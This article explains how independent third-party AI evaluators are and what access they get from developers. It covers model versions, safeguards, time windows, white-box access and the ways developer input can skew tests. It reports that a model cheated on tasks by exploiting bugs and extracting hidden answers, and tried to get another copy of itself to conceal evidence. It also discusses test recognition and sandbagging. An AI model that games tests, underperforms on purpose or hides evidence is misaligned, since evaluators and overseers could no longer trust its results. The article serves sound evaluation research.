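# Independence of third-party AI evaluators and their access to developers during evaluation design

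## What is a third-party AI evaluator, and what does independence mean?

Companies that build advanced AI models, called developers, test them before release, for example to find out whether a model can break into a computer network or give real help with a biological weapon. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that runs such tests or checks whether a developer's claims about its own safety work are true, without working under the developer's direction. Evaluators are useful because governments, customers and the public cannot look inside the company themselves, and because a company that wants to release a product has reasons to test it leniently.

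The developer being evaluated holds most of the information an evaluator needs to build a good test, and it also decides whether the evaluator gets access to the model at all. Working closely with the developer can help an evaluator avoid testing the wrong thing, but it may also lead the evaluator to test what the developer would like tested, or at least appear to. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers today largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what the public sees and how people read the results.

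### First, second and third parties

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, sorts evaluations along a spectrum of independence. First-party evaluation is done in-house. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own risk assessment teams. In second-party evaluation, the developer contracts an outsider. In September 2026, Anthropic contracted the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic funds that work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Third-party evaluation is done by someone independent. The prominent example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that is funded by donations and says it takes no funding from AI companies.

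In practice, whether an evaluator has a paid contract with a developer does not by itself show whether it is independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the Accenture contract as independent evaluation. METR takes no fee from Anthropic but still had to negotiate its terms with the company. Judging an evaluator's independence therefore requires looking at who makes which decisions during an evaluation.

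### What the developer controls, stage by stage

Take an evaluator that wants to know whether a new model would give a novice dangerous help with biology.

Before an outside evaluation begins, someone has to decide what question to ask and whether to involve an outsider at all. If the model is unreleased, the developer decides, because nobody else has access to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) described OpenAI's safety framework as promising outside tests only where OpenAI judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The developer also picks the tester, which is among experts' worries about Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

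In the design stage, the evaluator turns the question into a test. It writes the tasks, chooses which version of the model to test and which tools the model may use, and decides how to score the answers and what score would be alarming. The evaluator can do all of this itself, but without information from the developer it has to guess which version the developer plans to release, what safeguards will surround it, and whether the training data contained anything like the test questions.

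The developer also decides how much access to the model the evaluator gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same public access as ordinary users.

The developer decides how long outside evaluators have to test an unreleased model. A short deadline limits how many test questions they can ask, even though it leaves the questions themselves unchanged. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. The article compares this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least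 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

An evaluator may also need the developer's help to interpret results. If the model fails the biology tasks, it may lack the knowledge, a safeguard may have stepped in, or the evaluator may have done a poor job of elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the best a model can do. The developer may be much better placed to tell which explanation is right. METR faced a similar problem when it reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. METR's assessment depended on certain assumptions, which it asked Anthropic to confirm by completing a checklist. METR could not publish the answers at the time of its review, so readers were relying on METR, which was relying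 on Anthropic, for statements they could not see.

The final stage is writing and publishing the report. The developer may see a draft, but its control over that draft varies widely. METR sent participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) one week ahead to notify them, not to seek their approval, though it made minor edits after their comments. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, Reuters reported. Even an evaluator that may publish without approval can have to accept redactions, which are removals of information specified by the developer. The developer also publishes its own account of the testing in a "system card", the document that accompanies a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that companies sometimes do not name the outside evaluators they used.

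### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors face a similar conflict of interest, because the company whose books they check is usually also their client. Their profession distinguishes independence in fact, which means that the company does not sway the auditor's judgments, from independence in appearance, which means that an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that it does.

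An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. An accountant who owns shares in a client might audit that client scrupulously, but the audit would still fail on appearance because readers can't tell. Another accountant with no visible ties might soften a finding to keep the account. Independence in fact depends partly on a person's state of mind, so outsiders mostly have to judge by appearance. Because the test is how things appear to an informed observer, a shareholding or a side contract counts against an evaluator, but a rumour does not. Outsiders can only weigh the ties that somebody has disclosed to them.

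Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as a warning of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators have a similar problem because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An evaluator that loses the goodwill of one of these companies loses a good part of what it can study, whether or not the company paid it.

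METR is a useful test case because it has disclosed so much about itself. Some of these disclosures affect how independent it appears. NPR reports that METR disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre which also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. None of this shows that METR got anything wrong. METR gave more telling evidence about its independence in fact in its *Frontier Risk Report*, where it wrote that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected how it designed the process, as well as smaller judgment calls, such as how readily it pushed back on redactions. METR thereby acknowledged some influence,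 at least on procedure. Most evaluators disclose far less, and it would be perverse if an evaluator looked worse than its peers for being open about this.

### Money, organisation, analysis and the final text

Asking whether an evaluator "is independent" lumps together at least four things that a developer can compromise separately.

Independence depends partly on money, including payment in kind. METR takes no fee, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens (the units in which companies meter a model's use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR says that such benefits give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture outright. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should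 come from pooled or government sources.

Organisational independence concerns ownership, governance, other business and people. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for stricter conditions in a public letter of September 2026. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and that the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no reward that depends on its findings. Accenture's position seems to conflict with the condition on other business, because it also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools in large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged this potential conflict. Strict rules about personal ties,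 however, could exclude people with the necessary expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that anyone with that expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under assessment.

An evaluator has analytic autonomy if it decides the methods, analysis and interpretation, and editorial control if it decides what its published report says. METR's November 2026 report on the pace of development at Anthropic illustrates the difference. METR worked from internal company data over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown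 Calls* (2026) that METR had had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, but also that "We redacted a lot". He said the redactions were made because of commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing others how to go faster, and he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

METR took no fee and, by the company's own account, had analytic autonomy. But it did not have full editorial control, and the redactions limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates. The public saw the headline figure but only part of the analysis behind it. McCandlish's second reason may well be good, but outsiders cannot confirm that the redactions went no further than it required.

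An evaluator can also be free to publish but depend on others for the resources it needs to run tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it requires. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not those resources never reached more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing without a provider's consent. That criterion is sensible, because an evaluator has a reason to be careful about reporting unwelcome findings if the developer can end its access.

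### From the pilots of 2023 to the end of 2026

In the first half of 2023 METR, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the team had early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). It did not have the released version, which could handle longer inputs and solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that reliably judging the released model's risky capabilities would require tests on the final version and fine-tuning by the evaluators.

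Some people nonetheless saw METR as the laboratories' auditor, and METR later clarified that it had audited neither GPT-4 nor Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, so METR was neither entitled nor obliged to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that those findings would inform the decision to release, and METR's access was too limited for a proper evaluation. METR said its priority was the science of evaluation, and that it would welcome formal arrangements with guaranteed access, which it did not yet have.

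Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The team's work in 2023 could not give others that assurance, because whatever the team learned stayed with the companies.

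In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* named third-party evaluation as one of the key instruments for making the industry more transparent (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first real audits and place it at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems and staff.

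As of November 2026, METR, SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty do evaluations for Anthropic, which has also held talks with Hugging Face. SecureBio has tested at least one model for OpenAI. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

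## What does an evaluator need to learn from the developer before designing a test?

A developer can tell the evaluator in the biology example much of what it would otherwise have to guess. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied several things that an outsider could not have obtained. These included the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in its training); a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards; the model's unedited reasoning; a guide to help outside assessors set up OpenAI's Codex software; and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims (METR, 2026). Such information helps the evaluator avoid particular mistakes in designing a test.

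### The model, its settings and its safeguards

Developers may keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator can easily test a version that nobody will use. In 2025, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In a joint report on OpenAI's o1, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) warned that an updated version of the model might give different findings. A released model's name does not identify the exact version either. OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. An evaluator therefore needs an exact identifier for the version it is testing and an account of what the developer still plans to change.

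Settings can change the same model's results. OpenAI's card shows GPT-5.6's performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model puts into a problem. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in several steps. An evaluator that chooses too little effort or the wrong tools will underestimate the model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British institute's first year of testing, therefore recommends regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who have most experience of evaluating the model. Those staff know which prompts and tools have worked. The evaluator should still try others, because a recommended set-up shows only the abilities the developer has found so far.

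Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If an evaluator tunes its prompts on the same tasks it uses for its reported score, part of that score comes from the tuning. The evaluator can guard against this without the developer's help. *Best Practice*, guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using a handful of tasks to explore, 70 to 80 per cent to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result.

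Safeguards particularly complicate the biology test. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. With these safeguards on, the evaluator may record many refusals and learn little about what the model knows. UK AISI asks for both the version the developer will release and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. It also wants to be able to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model.

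Evaluators also need to test the model with its safeguards, because a novice using the finished product will encounter them. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asks the European Commission to secure access to versions with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate the upper limit of what the model can do, and tests with them estimate the risk that remains. To design tests of the remaining risk, the evaluator has to know which safeguards the developer plans to include at release.

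### Training data, internal results and release plans

If a model's training data included the test questions, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. Evaluators call this contamination. Keeping questions private reduces the risk, but evaluators also use public benchmarks, which developers may have collected along with other text from the internet. Only the developer can search its training data for those benchmarks.

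Information about training data can also help an evaluator decide what to test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what would help, including the topics a developer excluded, the share of the data with both harmless and harmful uses, and an estimate of how much of it got past the filters. A biology evaluator who knows that the developer removed certain virology papers can test whether the removal worked. Without that knowledge, the evaluator might use the few days it has on areas the model had little chance to learn, or miss an area the model knows well. The paper found no sign that any frontier developer had shared more than broad descriptions.

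The developer's own results help the evaluator check its test setup. Suppose the developer's staff score 60 per cent on a public benchmark and the evaluator scores 20 per cent with what should be the same model. The evaluator may have a broken tool, a bad prompt or a degraded copy of the model, and it should find out before running more important tests. UK AISI wants internal results for this kind of calibration. A score alone is of limited use, however, because a developer that reports only tests with safeguards on can make a model appear less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a way around them. Charnock and colleagues argue that full transcripts and reports would help evaluators see whether a poor result came from a real limit of the model or from weak testing.

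An evaluator also needs to know the developer's risk thresholds, the levels of capability at which the developer promises stronger precautions. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Knowing the thresholds helps the evaluator include tasks hard enough to show whether a model has crossed one, along with easier tasks that show how close it is if it hasn't. Companies publish their thresholds in general terms, so the evaluator may have to ask what evidence the company would accept as showing that a model had crossed one. The evaluator doesn't have to agree with the answer, and may well conclude that the company has set the threshold at the wrong level.

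An evaluator needs to know how the developer plans to release the model, because that determines whose use the test should imitate. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and then released it more broadly. Vetted partners present different risks from anonymous members of the public, as do users who can fine-tune a model from those who can only type questions to it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that when a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people designing tests for misuse need to be able to alter the model in the same ways that misusers will. An evaluator who didn't know about the plan would test a model that still refuses harmful requests, although anyone could train it to stop refusing once the weights were published.

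### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An evaluator can answer some of these questions only by looking inside the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) distinguish several depths of access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Charnock and colleagues also count access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, as black-box access. This reasoning can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal, or apparent underperformance, from a real lack of ability.

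Grey-box access lets an evaluator see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option on a multiple-choice question one time in a hundred. An evaluator with black-box access who asks the question 100 times has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never seeing that option. An evaluator who can read the probabilities sees the 1 per cent directly. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting leaves hidden, and so gives a more reliable estimate of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

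White-box access is full access to a model, including its activations (its internal signals as it works) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output). Evaluators can use it to look for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Tlaie and Farrell add a "de facto" white-box arrangement, in which the evaluator can indirectly run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it. That would partly answer the commercial objection that a competitor or a foreign state would pay a great deal for the weights. Even grey-box access carries some risk, because outsiders can use the probabilities it reveals to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

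White-box methods have done well on models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model, so there is little direct evidence that they are useful for the most advanced commercial systems, though it is reasonable to expect that they would be.

### The three access levels, and how long evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues combine these in a taxonomy with three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They divide information into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, and grade each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. From these they build three Access Levels, which they match to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies can sign the Code to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It calls for "appropriate"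 access but doesn't define that concretely.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, checkpoints, chain of thought and the option to turn filters off | Mostly minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control of sampling, and filter responses | Adds tool and sampling settings, and a detailed description of internal evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
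| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, scaffold design, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The match to the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, based on published information, so some private arrangements may go further. They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when a release decision depends on the result. They think companies could offer AL2 today without significant security risk. AL2 seems the minimum an evaluator should ask for when a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

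The label "best practice" makes the time companies give evaluators sound more generous than it is. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days, but they found no company that had given more than 20. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Very short windows continued into the second half of 2026, when SecureBio got four days with OpenAI's Astra.

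The number of days an evaluator has determines which tests it can choose. UK AISI divides its work into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Manual elicitation and some expert probing take another one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments take several weeks. These can include human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to measuring whether a model would help a novice, but they take longer than five days. A short window also makes everything else the developer hands over less useful, because the evaluator has no time to read it.

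Besides causing delay, a longer window gives the model more time to change. If the evaluator starts a month before release, the model may change during that month, and the evaluator may again end up testing the wrong version. UK AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and similar enough to the final model, but said that nobody had settled how to define "similar enough". The developer would have to tell the evaluator what had changed between the proxy and the final model.

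### Evaluations that ran into these limits

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an evaluation can go badly wrong even when the developer shares a lot with the evaluator. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbade. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

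Counting those attempts as failures, METR's standard method, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Because its own test had not settled the question, METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

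More information from OpenAI would probably not have fixed the measurement, since the problems came from the model and the tasks. Access was the limiting factor in assessing misbehaviour. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was open enough for OpenAI to catch. But if a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved or it may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR wrote that evaluators cannot tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

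Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had a related difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo raised the concern that it might have behaved well because it recognised a test. Apollo had access to the model for a week or less. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer's full evaluation reports and transcripts could help determine whether recognising the test explained the model's good behaviour.

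Other METR evaluations show what a developer's answers can add. METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's responses to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. Later that year, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, with no risk-relevant changes to its architecture, its training incentives or the means available to it. Testing a model's outputs could not establish all of that, so METR's conclusion would lose much of its support if OpenAI's account of its training was wrong or incomplete.

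### Facts from the developer, judgments by the evaluator

Much of what an evaluator needs to know is about the developer's own actions and plans: which version of the model it supplied, what data it trained the model on, how its safeguards work and how to switch them off, what it found in its own tests, and who it plans to let use the model. An evaluator can sometimes check these facts indirectly, but it cannot find them out alone.

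The evaluator must judge what to test for, which tasks represent it, how to score them and what results would count as alarming. Under the International Network's guidance, the evaluator decides why it is testing, defines precisely what it wants to measure, justifies its choice of tasks, and records its settings and whether safeguards were on. The guidance includes no stage for talks with the developer, but it covers only existing automated tests, which an evaluator can often run without such talks. The evaluator needs only the developer's reported scores, to check that it has not received a degraded copy of the model. METR's treatment of cheating was also a judgment, and it was the most consequential decision in the exercise because the estimates ran from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how cheating was counted. OpenAI could explain what the model had done, but it had no special claim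 to decide how METR should count it.

Elicitation involves both facts, such as which prompts worked for the developer, and judgments, such as whether the evaluator has tried hard enough. To handle this, UK AISI researches, reviews and approves its evaluations before it receives the model, including the scoring, the presentation of results and the kinds of headline claims to expect. Scientists in other fields use this practice, called preregistration, to stop themselves from changing a question once they have seen the data. UK AISI also writes rules for elicitation in advance, but leaves the final prompts and settings open until it has access. Its technical discussions with the company can then inform those choices without changing what the test is for.

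The developer can explain what its own threshold means, and the evaluator can decide separately whether that threshold is too high. In the longer term, UK AISI aims to define in advance which results would put a model above a threshold, and it thinks governments have a significant role in setting thresholds.

Readers usually cannot check a developer's factual answers, as with METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied a draft of an internal review. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, and it tried to mark where its own conclusions also relied on such evidence. This tells readers which conclusions depend on the company's word, though it doesn't make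 the evidence any easier to verify.

### Could an evaluator avoid contact altogether?

An evaluator could wait for release, buy public access and publish what it finds, without owing the developer anything or signing a confidentiality agreement. METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. An evaluator that uses only public information avoids that problem. Other researchers can also repeat its tests, which they cannot do if the tests used a model version that only one evaluator could access.

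Evaluations designed without the developer's help can produce useful results. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that some evaluations are "model neutral", meaning they can be designed without access to the particular model they will test. METR lists its model evaluations on a page called *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, where three of the 15 entries are labelled "No company involvement". All three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. In one of them, METR found without a private briefing that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 had autonomous capabilities similar to those of the leading models of late 2024.

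However, these developers publish the weights of many of their models, so an outsider can run them on its own computers, fine-tune them and study their internals. With a closed model, an outsider gets the finished product with its safeguards on, and often a limit on how many questions it can ask. Its questions also pass through the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to record them. UK AISI wants guarantees against logging for this reason, and Uuk supports a proposed power for the European Commission to make developers switch off logging that could track its evaluations. An evaluator that refuses all contact cannot negotiate such a guarantee, so the developer may see its secret questions the first time it uses them and may train the next model on them.

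Testing without contact with the developer can also reveal a danger far more convincingly than it can rule one out. If an evaluator with public access gets dangerous help from a model on questions the model has never seen, then the model can give such help, whatever the developer says. If the evaluator fails to get it, safeguards or poor prompts may be the reason. This kind of testing happens too late to inform the decision to release, and it cannot cover models that a company uses only internally.

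Avoiding contact with the developer is a sound policy for comparing released models, checking whether public safeguards hold and testing companies' public claims, but a poor one for deciding whether an unreleased model is safe enough to launch. Developers could reduce the need for contact by publishing more, as OpenAI did with its curves of performance against reasoning effort. But a developer cannot sensibly publish instructions for switching off its safeguards, or the weaknesses it has found in them, so an evaluator has to talk to the company to get that information.

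## How can contact with the developer bend the design of a test?

When an evaluator talks to a developer to gather facts, the developer can also influence the test, even without lying or applying pressure. An engineer who explains how a model works will probably also have opinions about which tasks are fair and which risks are far-fetched, and the evaluator has good reason to listen, because the engineer knows the model better than outsiders do.

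### Narrowing the test through access and time

A developer can shape a test by restricting access to the model, even without commenting on the design. Suppose a biology evaluator plans to fine-tune a model and the developer does not allow it. The evaluator can pull out or run the rest of the test. If it continues, it will learn only what the model can do for people who type questions into it. Its report may be entirely accurate, but a reader who hears that an outside organisation tested the model for biological risk may well assume that the test covered fine-tuning.

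Evaluators often have to accept such limits. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on privacy in outside testing, that evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to be evaluated.

A developer can also narrow the scope of a test after it has begun. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends setting out clear access rights in the agreement with the evaluators, because a developer might otherwise restrict access during the review or keep them from following up a worrying finding. A restriction imposed midway is more suspect than one agreed at the start, since the developer may by then have some idea of what the evaluators are about to find.

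Kalkar and colleagues want regulators to accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. That would remove much of the incentive to narrow a test, if evaluators were willing to report that finding about a company they hope to work with again.

Short deadlines also narrow a test, as SecureBio's four days with Astra did. An evaluator in a hurry will probably use the settings the developer recommends and has less time to question what the developer tells it, so a tight schedule strengthens every other kind of influence. The developer may not intend any of this, since a release date chosen to keep up with competitors has the same effect.

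### Suggesting settings, exclusions and thresholds

Developers can also comment on the test itself by proposing tasks, objecting to others as broken or unrealistic, or arguing about what score should count as alarming. The invented example below shows why such advice is hard for outsiders to judge.

An evaluator writes 100 tasks to test whether a model could help a novice with dangerous biology, and decides that a score of 55 per cent or more would be concerning. With default settings, the model solves 42. The developer recommends different settings, and the model then solves 58. The developer next reviews the tasks and says that 20 of them are flawed, including 18 that the model solved. The evaluator agrees and removes all 20.

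| Stage (invented example) | Tasks solved | Tasks counted | Score | Against the 55% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 42 | 100 | 42% | Below |
| Developer's recommended settings | 58 | 100 | 58% | Above |
| After removing 20 tasks | 40 | 80 | 50% | Below |

Both pieces of advice may be correct. The default settings may have given the model too little time to reason, and the developer made its own model look more dangerous by pointing this out. The 20 tasks may also have been flawed, for example because the questions revealed the answers or the scoring program accepted wrong answers. If both are true, 50 per cent is the best of the three estimates, and an evaluator that had refused to talk to the developer would have published 42 per cent and underestimated the model.

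A fifth of a test could plausibly be flawed. Expert mathematicians vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI maintains, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The next month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

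In the invented example, however, the developer may have searched the model's successes for reasons to discount them. If flaws had nothing to do with whether the model solved a task, a split as lopsided as 18 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the split doesn't prove that the search was biased, because some flaws make tasks easier, and an honest reviewer would also find those flaws mostly among the solved tasks.

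Other flaws make tasks harder, such as a scoring program that rejects correct answers. These flaws turn up among the unsolved tasks, which a developer hoping for a low score has little reason to check. In the example, 40 unsolved tasks remain. If eight of them were also broken, removing them would raise the score to 40 out of 72, or 55.6 per cent, which is back above the threshold. The developer could therefore be right about every task it objected to and still produce a misleading score by checking the solved tasks more carefully than the unsolved ones.

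A reader who sees only "50 per cent, below the threshold" cannot tell which of these things happened. Publishing the score and the reasons at each stage would help. The developer could also have left the tasks unchanged and argued for a threshold of 60 per cent, which would have made the score of 58 reassuring. Thresholds are especially open to this kind of argument because there is no way to check where concern should begin, as there is to check whether a task is broken.

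### Starting from the developer's view of the risk

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first estimate they hear, even when they have reason to set it aside. Suppose a developer opens the first meeting by saying its model knows textbook biology but gives little practical help in a laboratory. The evaluator may then write mostly textbook questions, because the model is supposed to be strong there. It may also treat a low score on practical tasks as confirmation and a high one as an anomaly to explain. In the invented example, the search for flawed tasks began only after the score had crossed the threshold. If the model had solved 42 tasks with the better settings, perhaps nobody would have looked for flaws.

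How strongly anchoring affects AI evaluators is an open question, though they are unlikely to be immune. Kalkar and colleagues call for research on how cognitive biases, conflicts of interest and working conditions affect evaluators' judgments, and suggest building on studies of auditors and other professionals. The developer's first estimate may also be right, and an evaluator that ignored it on principle would waste some of its few days. UK AISI settles its tasks and scoring before it receives a model, which offers some protection as long as the developer's briefing comes after they are settled.

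### Learning the test and training towards it

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. It can also run the test on many experimental versions of the model and keep the changes that improve the score. Either way, the score rises more than the ability the test is meant to measure.

A developer can sometimes game a test just by knowing how the evaluator will score it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier judged by its true positive rate, the share of real cases it flags. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100 per cent on that measure but be useless.

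AI testing has also been compared with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signals to detect the official test, and fully ran the emission controls only during it. Volkswagen could hardly have written that software without knowing the test procedure in detail. An AI developer wouldn't need such complex detection, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

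The developer would usually prefer a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities. It could train the model to refuse the test's particular questions, and the model would look safe while still answering similar ones.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Because the problems were unpublished, many people assumed that no AI company could train on them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI said on 20 December that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems, when most rival models managed about 2 per cent. That day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, though four earlier versions had not.

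In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to this change. To prevent leaks, the contractors who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email. Many of them did not know that an AI company was involved.

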